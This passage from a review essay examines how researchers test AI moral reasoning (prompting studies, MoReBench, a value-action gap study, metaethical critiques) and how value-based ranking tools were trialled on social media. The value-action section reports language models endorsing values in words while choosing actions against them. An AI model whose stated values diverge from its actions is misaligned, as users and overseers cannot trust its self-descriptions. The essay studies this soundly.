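- **Value Kaleidoscope:** 18,387 pairs of a situation and a value, which GPT-4 labelled and people checked.
- **UniMoral:** 582 real-world scenarios in English.
- **ETHICS:** 3,536 difficult cases about duties.
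- **MoralCoT:** 148 short stories about matters such as cutting in line or damaging property.

Every model was prompted in four ways: to give only a verdict, to give reasons and then a verdict, to use Schwartz's basic values and care ethics, and to reason from first principles. Reasoning from first principles means deriving the verdict from basic premises and definitions.

The researchers chose the last two prompts through trials on two of the models. They paired four lists of values with eight ethical theories. Schwartz's values with care ethics had the highest average accuracy, at 62.7%, but moral foundations theory with deontology was close behind at 62.3%. They also compared six ways of reasoning, such as weighing harms against benefits or considering everyone affected, and reasoning from first principles worked best.

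Averaging the published accuracies over all 12 models gives these results, in per cent:

| Dataset | Verdict only | Reasons first | Schwartz and care ethics | First principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Kaleidoscope | 68.5 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 73.8 |
| UniMoral | 63.8 | 65.7 | 67.0 | 69.3 |
| MoralCoT | 58.3 | 61.6 | 63.1 | 67.2 |
| ETHICS | 59.1 | 63.5 | 61.4 | 67.7 |

Chakraborty and colleagues used a regression that controlled for the model and the dataset to estimate each prompt's average gain in accuracy over the verdict-only prompt. Asking for reasons added 3.6 percentage points, Schwartz's values with care ethics added 3.7, and first principles added 7.3. They conclude that explicit moral structure consistently improves accuracy.

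Moral theory accounts for very little of the improvement in these figures. Naming ten values and an ethical theory gained only 0.1 points more than asking for reasons, and the most successful prompt named neither values nor a theory. The size of that prompt's advantage is slightly uncertain, because the researchers picked it as the best of six on the same four datasets they used to measure it.

On ETHICS, 8 of the 12 models did worse with the care ethics prompt than with the plain request for reasons. This may be because the dataset's labels reflect duties, while care ethics puts relationships first. If so, some models lost points for following the prompt. Accuracy against fixed labels doesn't show whether a model misapplied a theory or correctly applied one that conflicts with the labels.

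Structured prompts can also make a good answer worse. In one case, the model gave the expected verdict when it answered directly or gave its own reasons, but both structured prompts led it to the opposite verdict with a coherent justification. Chakraborty and colleagues think the model applied abstract norms too rigidly and neglected the practical and personal details.

The paper is inconsistent about whether small or large models benefit most from structured prompts. In the published scores, first principles added an average of 7.4 points for the five small models, 7.0 for the four medium ones and 6.6 for the three large ones, so size made little difference.

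### Training a small model on a large one's reasoning

For the training experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues used distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the output of a large "teacher". The teachers were Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Mistral Large (123 billion), and the student was Llama 3.2 (3 billion). Each teacher wrote out its reasoning and verdict for thousands of cases, and the student learned to reproduce them by minimising

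total loss = error in predicting the teacher's text + 0.5 × difference in meaning between the two sets of reasons

The second term should stop the student from copying the teacher's phrasing while missing its point.

Before training, the student was right on 53.7% of the ETHICS cases with first-principles prompts, barely better than guessing, while the Llama teacher was right on 75.4%. Training improved the student's accuracy on all three datasets in this experiment (which did not include MoralCoT), most of all with first-principles reasoning. The researchers report that this closed much of the gap with the teacher.

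The student model was trained on cases from the same datasets as its test questions, so it may have learned to reason better or to match the way those datasets are usually labelled. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by training another student on the same cases with only the teacher's verdicts, and by testing both on a dataset that neither had seen.

The gains from prompting may also be smaller for 2026 models. Many recent models already write out their reasoning before they answer, so a prompt that asks for reasons may add little. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) is a newer comparison of prompting strategies for moral reasoning and safety. A direct replication would run the four prompts on current models and check whether the first-principles prompt still performs best.

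### Agreement with people and with experts

The accuracy figures above measure agreement with labels, which is the least demanding kind of moral test. Early examples include Delphi, a 2021 program trained to predict people's verdicts on everyday actions, and the older moral Turing test, which a machine passes if judges can't tell its moral answers from a person's. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, find that existing evaluations still focus mainly on whether models match human judgements.

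Many of these tests adapt questionnaires that psychologists designed for people. For example, MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a benchmark that turns the six moral foundations into questions with two options. A questionnaire can be informative about people because psychologists have compared people's answers with their behaviour. A language model may give the same answers only because the questionnaire, or an article about it, was in its training data.

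Agreement with experts is a higher standard, provided that the experts agree with each other. The ethicists who checked GenEth's rules agreed with each other on most questions, but Anderson and Anderson deliberately limited their program to cases where a consensus was likely. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) assess several aspects of moral competence, which they define as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. They also compare AI systems with philosophers.

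A verdict alone shows little about a model's competence, whoever sets the standard for a correct answer. Suppose the care robot's model gives the verdict that the robot should not hide the tablet. That verdict may depend on the woman's refusal, or the model may reject anything that involves both medicine and secrecy. In the second case, it would also wrongly stop a nurse from keeping a patient's diagnosis secret from a nosy neighbour.

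### Grading the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) uses 1,000 moral dilemmas to test whether a model considers the right things, regardless of what it decides. In 58.6% of them, a person asks for advice, for instance on whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. In the rest, an AI agent must make a decision itself, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

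The researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of them with doctorates. For each dilemma, one expert listed at least 20 things that good reasoning should include or avoid, and another reviewed the list. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically harmful). The 1,000 lists contain 23,018 criteria in total. A language model checks each response against the list for its own dilemma, one criterion at a time. A response satisfies a positive criterion by meeting it and a negative one by avoiding it:

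score = 100 × total weight of satisfied criteria ÷ total weight of all criteria (ignoring minus signs)

A list for the care robot might include noting that the woman is competent (+3), suggesting that someone ask why she refused (+2), mentioning side effects (+1), and recommending deception (−3). Ignoring signs, the weights add up to 9. A response that does the first two and avoids deception earns 8 of the 9 points, for a score of 89. If it does the first two but recommends the hidden tablet, it earns 5 points and still scores 56. As with the weighted sum for autonomy, good points elsewhere can make up for a serious wrong.

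The researchers tested whether the criteria favour one side of a dilemma by having experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sides averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is the best evidence that *MoReBench* grades reasoning separately from verdicts, although 30 cases are too few to rule out a bias in some kinds of dilemma.

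The researchers tested 14 models from 2025 and graded mainly their "thinking traces", the text a reasoning model produces before its final answer. The table shows the percentage of criteria that the traces satisfied:

| What the criteria cover | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 81.1 | 72.0 | 85.5 |
| Setting out the reasoning clearly | 53.6 | 32.1 | 71.0 |
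| Identifying what matters in the case | 52.7 | 32.1 | 69.1 |
| Helping to resolve the dilemma | 50.1 | 27.0 | 71.1 |
| Weighing considerations against each other | 47.9 | 26.9 | 65.1 |

The paper's text gives an average of 41.5% for the last row, but the models' scores in its table average 47.9%. On either figure, the models were much better at avoiding harmful advice than at weighing considerations against each other. Avoiding harmful advice is also easier, since a model can do so by giving no advice.

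The ranking of models is less reliable because the thinking traces of open models are complete, while those of closed models are usually summaries, which may leave out some considerations. This could partly explain why Google's Gemini models came last on most criteria and the open Qwen3 models did so well. The researchers acknowledge that the two kinds of trace are not strictly comparable.

Length also affects the scores, because a longer trace has more chances to mention something on the list. In all five model families with more than one size, a small or medium model beat the largest one. The researchers therefore calculated a second score by dividing the first by the average length in thousands of characters. With this correction, the largest model came first in four of the five families. But a model that scores 60 in 3,000 characters falls to 20, while one that scores 30 in 1,000 characters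 stays at 30, even though a patient might well prefer the more thorough answer.

The automatic grader makes mistakes too. Two human experts who checked the same responses agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The grader's F1 score against the experts was at least 0.76. The best alternative reached 0.77 but cost about 80 times as much to run. Errors of this size affect an average over hundreds of dilemmas less than they affect the score of a single answer.

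*MoReBench* reports that scores on mathematics, coding and general reasoning tests do not predict moral reasoning, with correlations between −0.25 and 0.22. With only 14 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. It could also have missed one between the scores for a model's thinking trace and its final answer, which had a non-significant correlation of 0.47 after correction for length and only 0.21 without it. A hospital choosing a model to advise patients would need to grade the answers as well as the traces, because the patients see the answers.

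### Reasoning under a named theory

A separate part of *MoReBench* measures fidelity, meaning whether a model told to use a theory reasons as that theory requires. It has 30 dilemmas for each of five theories, and the experts wrote each dilemma's criteria strictly from the relevant theory's point of view. The five include Scanlon's contractualism and David Gauthier's contractarianism, which differs in basing moral rules on what self-interested people would accept for their mutual benefit.

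The models averaged 65.9% on Kantian deontology and 64.8% on Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, compared with 58.0% on Aristotle's virtue ethics and 56.7% on Gauthier's contractarianism. Scores for Scanlon's contractualism ranged from 41.3% to 72.0%. Scores varied most on virtue ethics, from 27.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 74.7% for the larger Qwen3 model. The researchers suggest that models may do better on deontology and utilitarianism because people have written more about them, or because people who rate answers during training implicitly use them.

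A simpler possibility is that the 30 dilemmas for virtue ethics were harder, or that the experts who wrote them were stricter, since the dilemmas and criteria differ from theory to theory. The statistical analysis controls for differences between models but not between dilemmas. Using the same dilemmas for every theory would help, although the criteria would still differ.

The variation between models may matter more to a designer than the ranking of theories. If a robot maker writes "reason as a virtue ethicist" in a prompt, one model could follow the theory closely and another very little, even though their text might sound equally Aristotelian.

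### When the wording changes

A model with sound moral judgement should give the same verdict when only the wording of a case changes. Testers can check this by rewording the case or swapping the order of the options, and counting how often the verdict changes. For example, they can describe the hidden tablet as "medicine dissolved in her tea" in one version and "a drink prepared with her medication" in another. The new wording has to keep every relevant fact. If the second version no longer implies that the woman is unaware of the medicine, a different verdict may be correct.

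In Chakraborty and colleagues' tests on ETHICS, Mistral-Nemo was right in 59.3% of cases when asked only for a verdict and 73.8% when asked to reason from first principles. It must therefore have changed its answer in at least 14.5% of the same cases, or more than 500 of them. The changes made the model more accurate on average, but they also show that its verdicts depend partly on how someone chose to instruct it.

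Changes across different cases are harder to interpret. Jokinen presents Conscience Conflict, a set of six high-stakes dilemmas with three options each, and reports that five open models shifted sharply between ethical frameworks from one dilemma to the next. Such shifts would be a fault in a system meant to follow Kant, but they could be good judgement under principlism, since a doctor may rightly put autonomy first for one patient and avoiding harm first for another. A tester can therefore call a model inconsistent only when it treats two cases differently even though they are alike in everything that matters morally.

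### Stated values and chosen actions

A model can reason well about a value and then act against it. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, looked for such gaps in seven models. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics to get 132 settings, such as health in Nigeria or politics in Germany, and used 56 values from Schwartz's theory in each.

For every value and setting, a model rated how far it agreed with the value and, in a separate task, chose between two short descriptions of behaviour, one that served the value and one that opposed it. Shen and colleagues used eight wordings of each task and averaged the results, which reduces the influence of any single wording but hides how much the answers varied across wordings.

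The researchers describe the gap between stated values and actions as substantial. The best model, GPT-4o-mini, had an average F1 score of 0.56, and the worst, GPT-3.5-turbo, had 0.18. Yet for each model, the two answers disagreed in only 14% to 19% of the 7,392 comparisons.

Both descriptions are accurate, because F1 here measures only how well the model's rejections of values match. Suppose a model judges 100 values. It accepts 72 in both tasks and rejects 12 in both. It rejects another 8 in words but chooses actions that serve them, and it accepts the last 8 in words but chooses actions that do not serve them. The two tasks agree in 84 cases, but the F1 score is (2 × 12) ÷ (2 × 12 + 8 + 8) = 0.6. If the model's judgements in the two tasks were unrelated and it still rejected 20 values in each, they would agree in about 68 cases.

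F1 is the better measure for someone worried about values that a model claims to reject, such as power over other people. Someone who wants to know how often a model contradicts itself should look at the percentage. Neither figure shows the direction of the mismatch, and this differed greatly between models:

| Model | Accepts the value, acts against it | Rejects the value, acts on it | Share of all comparisons |
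|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 36 | 1,385 | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 415 | 729 | 15.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 903 | 203 | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o | 626 | 427 | 14.2% |

Several models were also less consistent in African and Asian settings. GPT-4o-mini's F1 score was 0.67 for the United States and 0.47 for the Philippines, and Llama 3.3's was 0.51 for the United States and 0.30 for Uganda. A developer who tested only American settings would overestimate how well a model's stated values predict its choices elsewhere.

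Some of the mismatches may come from errors in the test. A language model wrote the descriptions of behaviour, and when people from the relevant cultures checked a sample of 90, they judged 88% of the actions correct. If the other 12% did not express the intended value, they could account for a good part of a 15% mismatch.

Other mismatches may be reasonable. In one example, a model says it agrees with loyalty, but would rather publicly criticise members of its religious group when it disagrees with them than support them in every instance. Many loyal people would make the same choice, since they also value honesty. In another, a model rejects social power but chooses to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines. The test counts this as seeking dominance, though it could equally describe a competent manager.

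The models also only choose between sentences. A model that picks "I ask before sharing a patient's records" has no records to share, no deadline, and no user insisting that it share them. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that forced choices may oversimplify real decisions, and they recommend letting models propose actions freely and respond over a whole conversation. A stronger test would be to put the model in charge of a simulated clinic's records and observe what it shares.

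### The dispute over ground truth

Every test so far compares a model with a standard that somebody chose. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that no such test can measure whether a system is ethical. A benchmark consists of a dataset and a way of scoring answers to it, so it needs correct answers. For ethics, this means that moral facts must exist and the benchmark's designers must be able to know them. Philosophers dispute both claims. Some hold that moral claims express attitudes and are neither true nor false, and others that all moral claims are false because nothing in the world makes them true.

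LaCroix and Luccioni add that researchers often use proxies for the missing facts. The Moral Machine, an online game, asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. A car that matched the average answer would reproduce those people's judgements, which may be wrong. Moral dilemmas are an especially poor source of correct answers, because philosophers design them to bring out conflicts between intuitions or theories.

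Their last objection would apply even if moral facts existed and everyone knew them. The real world produces endless rare situations, so no dataset can include them all. In an unfamiliar situation, a chess program may lose a game, but a program that gives medical advice may harm somebody.

The first objection is strong against the claim that a model scored 90% on ethics, but much weaker against a test that states its standard. The part of *MoReBench* on named theories tests whether a model reasons as a Kantian would, and an expert can judge that without accepting Kant's theory. Similarly, a hospital can check whether a model applies its consent rules before anyone has settled whether moral facts exist. Both tests measure fidelity to a standard but cannot justify the standard.

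LaCroix and Luccioni similarly propose that researchers talk about values instead of ethics, because it is then obvious that somebody has to specify which values and whose. They kept this argument in the version they published in 2025. They also regard values as "unambiguously relative". Many philosophers would dispute that claim, but a reader can reject it and still want the developers of every benchmark to state its standard.

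The objection about rare situations applies to any test, because no test can cover every case. Examiners cannot test medical students on every disease they will see, so they choose cases that require the same skills as the rest. A moral test could do this too, but only if its designers know which skills produce good judgement in unfamiliar cases and can show that their questions require those skills.

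### From correct outputs to moral competence

Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues distinguish moral performance from moral competence in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). A model performs well if it produces morally appropriate outputs, and it is competent if it produces them *because of* morally relevant considerations. They argue that competence matters for predicting how a model will behave and for deciding how far the public should trust it. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one co-author works, gives the example of a model that decides who receives an organ transplant. Such a model will meet combinations of patients that no test contained.

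This is the most promising reply to LaCroix and Luccioni, because people who disagree about a verdict may still agree on what matters. Two doctors might reach opposite decisions in the catheter case in the first section but still agree that the patient's comfort, prospects and wishes are relevant and the patient's surname is not. A test could then penalise a model whose answer changes with the surname, without assuming that either doctor was right.

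Haas and colleagues recommend a combination of adversarial and confirmatory evaluations. Roughly, an adversarial evaluation tries to expose a model that gives good answers for bad reasons, while a confirmatory one looks for positive evidence of the ability. For the care robot, testers could change one fact at a time and state in advance what should happen:

| Change to the case | What a competent model should do |
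|---|---|
| The woman's name or the colour of the cup | Keep its verdict |
| She is delirious and will die without the medicine | Reconsider, because her refusal now carries less weight |
| She agreed last week to have the tablet dissolved in her tea | Notice that she may no longer object |
| The case does not say whether she understands the risks | Ask, or say that the answer depends on it |

A model that has learned to output "never hide medicine" would pass the first of these tests and fail the rest. The table does not specify the final verdict for the delirious woman, so a strict deontologist and a consequentialist could both use it. They would both have to assume that delirium matters, which is a moral judgement, though few people would reject it.

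A good result on such tests would show only that the model's answers depend on the right facts. The reasons it gives could still be a plausible story that doesn't reflect how it reached its decision. Testers can look for this by checking whether the reasons mention the fact that changed the verdict. If the model reverses its answer when the woman becomes delirious but attributes the reversal to the price of the medicine, its explanation is unreliable.

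People can also disagree about which considerations are relevant. Some families believe that relatives should take part in a patient's medical decisions, and others regard this as interference. A test that penalised a model for considering the family's wishes would measure conformity to one of these views. Haas and colleagues see moral pluralism as a challenge that requires a new standard for AI systems used worldwide. Of the experts who contributed to *MoReBench*, 89% came from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. Recruiting experts from more countries would show where their lists of relevant considerations differ, but someone would still have to decide which list a model in a particular hospital should follow.

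## Testing what value-aware tools change in practice

To find out whether a tool has an effect, researchers have to compare what people decide with the tool to what they would have decided without it. A doctor whose decision matches the tool's scores may have been planning that decision anyway.

### What each kind of study can show

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether showing doctors autonomy and beneficence scores leads to fewer invasive procedures on dying patients. It could run any of these studies:

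| Study | What the researchers do | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop | Watch doctors try the tool on invented cases | Whether doctors understand it and what ideas it prompts |
| Interview | Ask doctors who have used it about their experience | How doctors think it affected them, and why some ignore it |
| Vignette experiment | Give doctors written cases and show the scores to a random half | Whether the scores change answers on paper |
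| Before-and-after comparison | Count procedures before and after the tool arrives | Whether practice changed, but not why |
| Randomised field experiment | Give the tool to a random half of the medical teams | Whether the tool changed real decisions |

In a before-and-after comparison, changes that would have happened anyway can look like effects of the tool. Suppose 30% of these patients had an invasive procedure in the year before the tool arrived and 22% in the year after. If the rate on similar wards without the tool fell from 31% to 25% over the same period, perhaps because of new guidelines, only about 2 points of the 8-point drop can be attributed to the tool.

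A vignette experiment avoids this problem, but a doctor reading a case on a screen doesn't face the pressures of a real one, such as an anxious family waiting outside. The study that found more trust in contractualist robots has a similar limit, because it measured people's opinions of robots rather than their experience of living with one. VALAWAI's medical demonstration, which uses simulated patients, is at an earlier stage of testing than any of the studies in the table.

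### Two toolkits and seventeen researchers

Toolkits for designers are meant to make people think about values while they build a system. Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits*, tested two of them in four online workshops with 17 early-career researchers, 11 of them master's students. The participants imagined they were building a chatbot to help people manage their health, and listed what their team should do to make it responsible. They spent 30 minutes using cards from Nokia and 30 minutes using cards from MIT. Each Nokia card names a practice, such as checking how well a system performs for different groups of people, and has a box for notes. Each MIT card describes a possible blind spot, with examples and recommendations.

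| Order | Ideas with the Nokia cards | Ideas with the MIT cards |
|---|---|---|
| Nokia first (8 people) | 84 | 35 |
| MIT first (9 people) | 69 | 42 |

Participants came up with more ideas, and a wider range of them, with the Nokia cards, whichever set they used first. But there were 20 Nokia cards and only 7 MIT cards, and participants had about 8 ideas per Nokia card and 11 per MIT card. They also already knew the Nokia cards when the brainstorming began, because they had spent the first part of the workshop matching them to a list of human values. Two of the four researchers worked at Nokia Bell Labs, although they removed the maker's name from the copy participants used.

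Nobody brainstormed without cards, so the counts don't show that either toolkit works better than having none. The participants' complaints are more useful. One pointed out that the Nokia tool would report progress whatever they typed into the boxes. Another knew little about the law and said the cards "did not provide any help except highlighting my ignorance". All of them liked MIT's examples, but one thought a case study probably limited people to one view of the problem, and a few found the recommendations vague.

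A toolkit's makers can learn what to fix from comments like these. But the chatbot was fictional, so the comments can't show whether any of the ideas would have been kept until launch.

### Who has the power to act on a toolkit

In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) suggest why good ideas might not reach a product. They analysed the text and documentation of 27 AI ethics toolkits, 16 of which came wholly or partly from technology companies. Most treat ethics as technical work for individual developers, such as measuring bias in a model, even when they also describe fairness as a social problem. Many urge developers to consult the people a system will affect, but give little guidance on how to find them or how much influence they should have. One toolkit recommends bringing in a "neutral" researcher without explaining what would make someone neutral.

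Almost none of the toolkits discuss moral theory. They appeal instead to human rights, "responsible innovation" or the law. Audit-AI, for example, takes its discrimination tests from US hiring rules, which may be a poor guide to fairness in a hospital or in another country.

The toolkits also leave out workplace politics. A developer might run a fairness test two weeks before launch and find that the health chatbot gives worse advice in Spanish, but her manager may launch it anyway. Earlier research by Madaio and others found that pressure for quick releases discourages developers from raising ethical concerns at all. Wong and colleagues therefore want toolkits to treat ethics as a problem for collective action, so that it doesn't depend on one employee's courage.

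They read toolkits instead of observing teams, so their analysis shows what the toolkits omit but not how much the omissions matter. They collected the toolkits in 2021 and chose them for variety, so the proportions may not hold for toolkits in general. Still, the criticism also applies to value-aware software. If a hospital's tool gives a protocol a low score for autonomy, patients benefit only if someone has the authority and a reason to change it.

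Wong and colleagues describe earlier studies of toolkits, which used surveys, interviews and simulated scenarios. One examined how practitioners use toolkits at work. By their account, none compared the products shipped by teams that had a toolkit with those shipped by teams that didn't. A company could do this by giving a toolkit to a random half of its teams and having outsiders examine the finished products without knowing which teams had it.

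### Turning a survey into a scoring instruction

The strongest evidence that ranking by explicit values changes people comes from social media. Platforms already rank posts for every user, and researchers can alter the ranking with a browser extension, without the platform's help.

*Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) starts from a survey that political scientists use to measure antidemocratic attitudes. The survey covers eight attitudes: dislike of the other party's supporters, support for undemocratic practices, support for political violence, support for undemocratic candidates, opposition to cooperation between the parties, distrust of people in general, avoidance of the other party's supporters, and biased evaluation of political facts. In one item, respondents say whether their own party should refuse to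 accept the results of elections it loses.

A post cannot answer a survey, so Jia and colleagues had to turn each attitude into something a reader could find in a text:

1. Two researchers wrote a guide for rating how far a post would promote each attitude, from 1 (not at all) to 3 (strongly). For dislike of the other party's supporters, they looked for partisan name-calling and for emotion or exaggeration. A post with neither gets 1, a post with one of them gets 2, and a post with both gets 3.
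2. They rated 405 public political posts from Facebook and added up the eight ratings, which gave each post a total from 8 to 24.
3. They put the same guide into prompts for GPT-4, refined the prompts on 205 of the posts, and tested them on the other 200.

The two researchers agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.895 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). GPT-4's totals also agreed well with theirs, at 0.78, but its ratings of support for undemocratic practices agreed much less, at −0.09. The researchers had given 99% of the test posts the lowest rating for this attitude, so always choosing that rating would have been right 99% of the time, compared with 72.5% for GPT-4.

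The guide may be part of the problem. Under its instructions for this attitude, a post gets 3 if it supports an undemocratic practice, calls people names and is emotional or exaggerated. It gets 2 if it supports no such practice but contains name-calling or emotion. The lowest rating is only for posts with none of these features. An angry post that defends fair elections could get 2, while a calm post that proposes closing polling stations in the other party's areas fits none of the three descriptions. At least for this attitude, the score partly measures tone, so a feed that used it could favour a post that attacks democracy politely over one that defends it rudely.

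### Sixty posts on a mock website

Jia and colleagues first tested the human ratings. In March 2023, they randomly assigned 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans to one of six feeds, each with 60 political posts, or to no feed at all. Participants spent about seven minutes reading on average, then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 to 100. This table shows how their hostility compared with that of people who saw the posts ranked by engagement (likes, shares and comments):

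| Feed | Difference in hostility |
|---|---|
| No feed | −8.1 |
| Posts with high antidemocratic scores moved down | −5.0 |
| Newest posts first | −4.8 |
| High-scoring posts replaced | −4.5 |
| High-scoring posts hidden behind a warning | −3.2 |
| Balanced between left and right | −1.0 |

Moving the high-scoring posts down made people less hostile than ranking by engagement did. But showing the newest posts first worked just as well, although that feed does not represent any value. Much of the benefit may therefore come from dropping the engagement ranking rather than from adding democratic values. People were, however, more satisfied with the feed that replaced high-scoring posts than with the one that showed the newest first, and they saw the feed with warnings as a greater threat to free speech than any other.

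The statistics for this experiment are weaker than they look. Jia and colleagues planned to correct for comparing many pairs of feeds, but the p-value they report for moving posts down (0.02) matches the result of an uncorrected test. Correcting for all 21 pairs would raise it to about 0.4.

A replication gives better reason to believe the result. In June 2023, the researchers showed each of 558 new participants a feed ranked by engagement, human scores or GPT-4's scores. Average hostility was 74.8 with the engagement ranking, 69.0 with the human scores and 69.3 with GPT-4's. This suggests that the model's errors did little to weaken the feed's effect. The experiment did not include a feed with the newest posts first, so it does not show whether ranking by scores works better than that simpler method.

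### Ten days on X

Participants on the mock website knew they were in a study and saw only political posts. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a test on people's own X feeds. The preprint, which preceded a 2025 article in *Science*, covers 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans who installed a browser extension in summer 2024, during a presidential election campaign.

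The experiment lasted ten days. For the first three, the extension changed no one's feed. For the next seven, it changed the feeds of a random half of each of two groups. In a group of 727, it moved down posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. In a group of 529, it added such posts from the feeds of other participants with the same political leaning.

To find these posts, a small program first picked out the political ones. GPT-3.5 then answered a yes-or-no question about each of the eight attitudes, and a post with at least four yeses counted. In the first group, the extension moved it down by this much:

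places moved = position in the feed × number of yeses × 10

The third post in a feed would drop 150 places if it had five yeses. The median participant viewed 94 posts a day, so few would scroll that far. Exposure to these posts fell by 91% compared with the control group.

Piccardi and colleagues cite the check by Jia and colleagues as evidence that the scores match human judgement. But that check used ratings from 1 to 3 on Facebook posts, while the new scores use yes-or-no questions about posts on X. Some of the new questions are very broad. For example, a post may count as a biased evaluation of political facts if it discusses a controversial issue from a political standpoint, as much ordinary argument does. About a third of the political posts in participants' feeds had four or more "yes" answers, and the share was somewhat higher for Republicans (34%) than for Democrats (29%).

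Inaccurate scores would not undermine the main result, because the random assignment still shows what this particular ranking did to people. They would make it harder to know why it worked. The effects, on scales from 0 to 100, were:

| Outcome | Fewer such posts | More such posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth, in short surveys within the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
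| Anger, within the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, within the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

This is much stronger evidence than a workshop or a mock website. People were reading their own feeds, opposite changes had opposite effects, and the researchers found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. About three-quarters of participants said the extension had not affected their experience, so few could have adjusted their answers to please the researchers.

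The effect is small, however, at 2.1 degrees (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). Piccardi and colleagues compare it to about three years of rising hostility between American parties, but feeling warmer the day after an experiment is not the same as reversing three years of hardening opinion.

Nobody knows whether the effect lasted, because the final survey came the day after the experiment ended. The changes in anger and sadness did not show up in that survey, which suggests they passed quickly. Piccardi and colleagues reply that a platform would apply the ranking all the time, so the effect would not need to outlast it. This is reasonable if people keep reacting to their feeds in the same way, but they may get used to a calmer feed.

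The ranking also had no significant effect on the other seven attitudes after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. It made people feel slightly warmer towards their opponents but didn't detectably change their support for political violence or undemocratic practices, so a platform could fairly advertise it as reducing hostility but not as protecting democracy.

Moving down a third of the political posts makes the whole feed less political, and that alone might explain the change in warmth, regardless of how the posts were scored. The mock website provides some evidence against this explanation, because every post there was political and moving the high-scoring ones down still seemed to help. A direct test would add a group whose extension moves down the same number of political posts at random. Another group could see the newest posts first, since that feed did well in the earlier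 experiment.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on how much people used X, liked posts or shared them. People shown fewer hostile posts spent 42.2 minutes on the site, compared with 46.8 in the control group. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.10), particularly since people shown more hostile posts also spent less time there than their control group. But a company that earns money from attention would want a larger experiment before concluding that the change wouldn't reduce its revenue.

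### Letting users choose the values

In the experiments above, the researchers chose the values, but Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) let users of X choose their own in *Alexandria*. The team collected 145 values from six published lists, including general theories of human values and studies of what online communities care about. They then removed values that a reader could not identify in a single post, such as diversity of content, and merged those that tended to occur together, which left a library of 78.

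The user gives each chosen value a weight, up to 1 to see more of it or down to −1 to see less. GPT-4o-mini rates how strongly each post expresses the value, as 0, 1 or 2, and a browser extension sorts the posts by

score of a post = sum over chosen values of (rating × weight)

Suppose someone gives informativeness a weight of 0.8, humour 0.5 and spam −1. A very informative post without jokes scores 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. A slightly informative but very funny one scores 0.8 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.8, so it ranks first. A very informative post that is also obvious spam scores 1.6 − 2 = −0.4 and ranks last.

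The sum can count the same quality several times. The library has separate entries for wisdom, usefulness, helpfulness and knowledgeable people, so a user who raises all four credits one useful post four times. On average, people with the full library set weights for about half of the 78 values, and the combined effect of these weights could easily outweigh the value they care about most.

To check the model's ratings, the researchers had five people rate 30 posts for each of 12 values. The model correctly identified whether a value was present 81% of the time. Its average error on the three-point scale was 0.45, while a single person's rating differed from the average of the other four by 0.61. The model is therefore good at predicting what an average reader would see in a post, but an individual Alexandria user may mean something different by a value such as "wisdom".

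Kolluri and colleagues then interviewed 12 people, each of whom tried the tool with one of the six lists and then with the whole library. Ten preferred the library, but everyone tried it second, so some may have preferred it because they had learned how the tool worked.

The researchers also ran an experiment with 257 people, who used the tool for ten minutes with either the library or a single list. People gave equality an average weight of 0.50 with a single list, but only 0.07 with the whole library. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that people with more choice chose more specific values instead, such as tolerance. Another possibility is that some people never reached equality among the 78 options. Asking participants afterwards whether they still wanted more posts about equality would help distinguish these explanations.

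The experiment recorded which values people chose but did not measure how reading the new feed affected them. Kolluri and colleagues leave long-term effects to future work and warn that people might select only values that fit their politics. If they do, a tool that gives users more control could increase the hostility that Piccardi and colleagues were trying to reduce.

### Ethical advice in the clinic

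The published work on hospital tools covered here includes nothing comparable to the experiment on X. None of the work on VALAWAI, Hospital del Mar, GenEth or METHAD includes a trial of whether ethical feedback changes doctors' decisions. These projects cover only part of medicine, so another group may have run one.

A hospital running a randomised trial of the scores would have to randomise whole medical teams, because a doctor who sees the scores for one patient may treat the next patient differently even without them. If the scores reduced the share of patients who had an invasive procedure from 30% to 25%, a trial that randomised individual patients would need about 1,250 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Randomising teams would require more patients, so several hospitals would probably have to take part.

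Researchers could start with a vignette experiment, which is far cheaper than a large trial. Doctors would read cases like the one with the catheter, and a random half would also see the scores. If the scores did not change decisions in these written cases, a large trial would have little point. If they did, the researchers could add a group that sees only a reminder to consider the four principles. A reminder costs almost nothing and may work as well as a computed score, just as the newest-first feed worked as well as the one built on democratic values.

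### How such studies mislead

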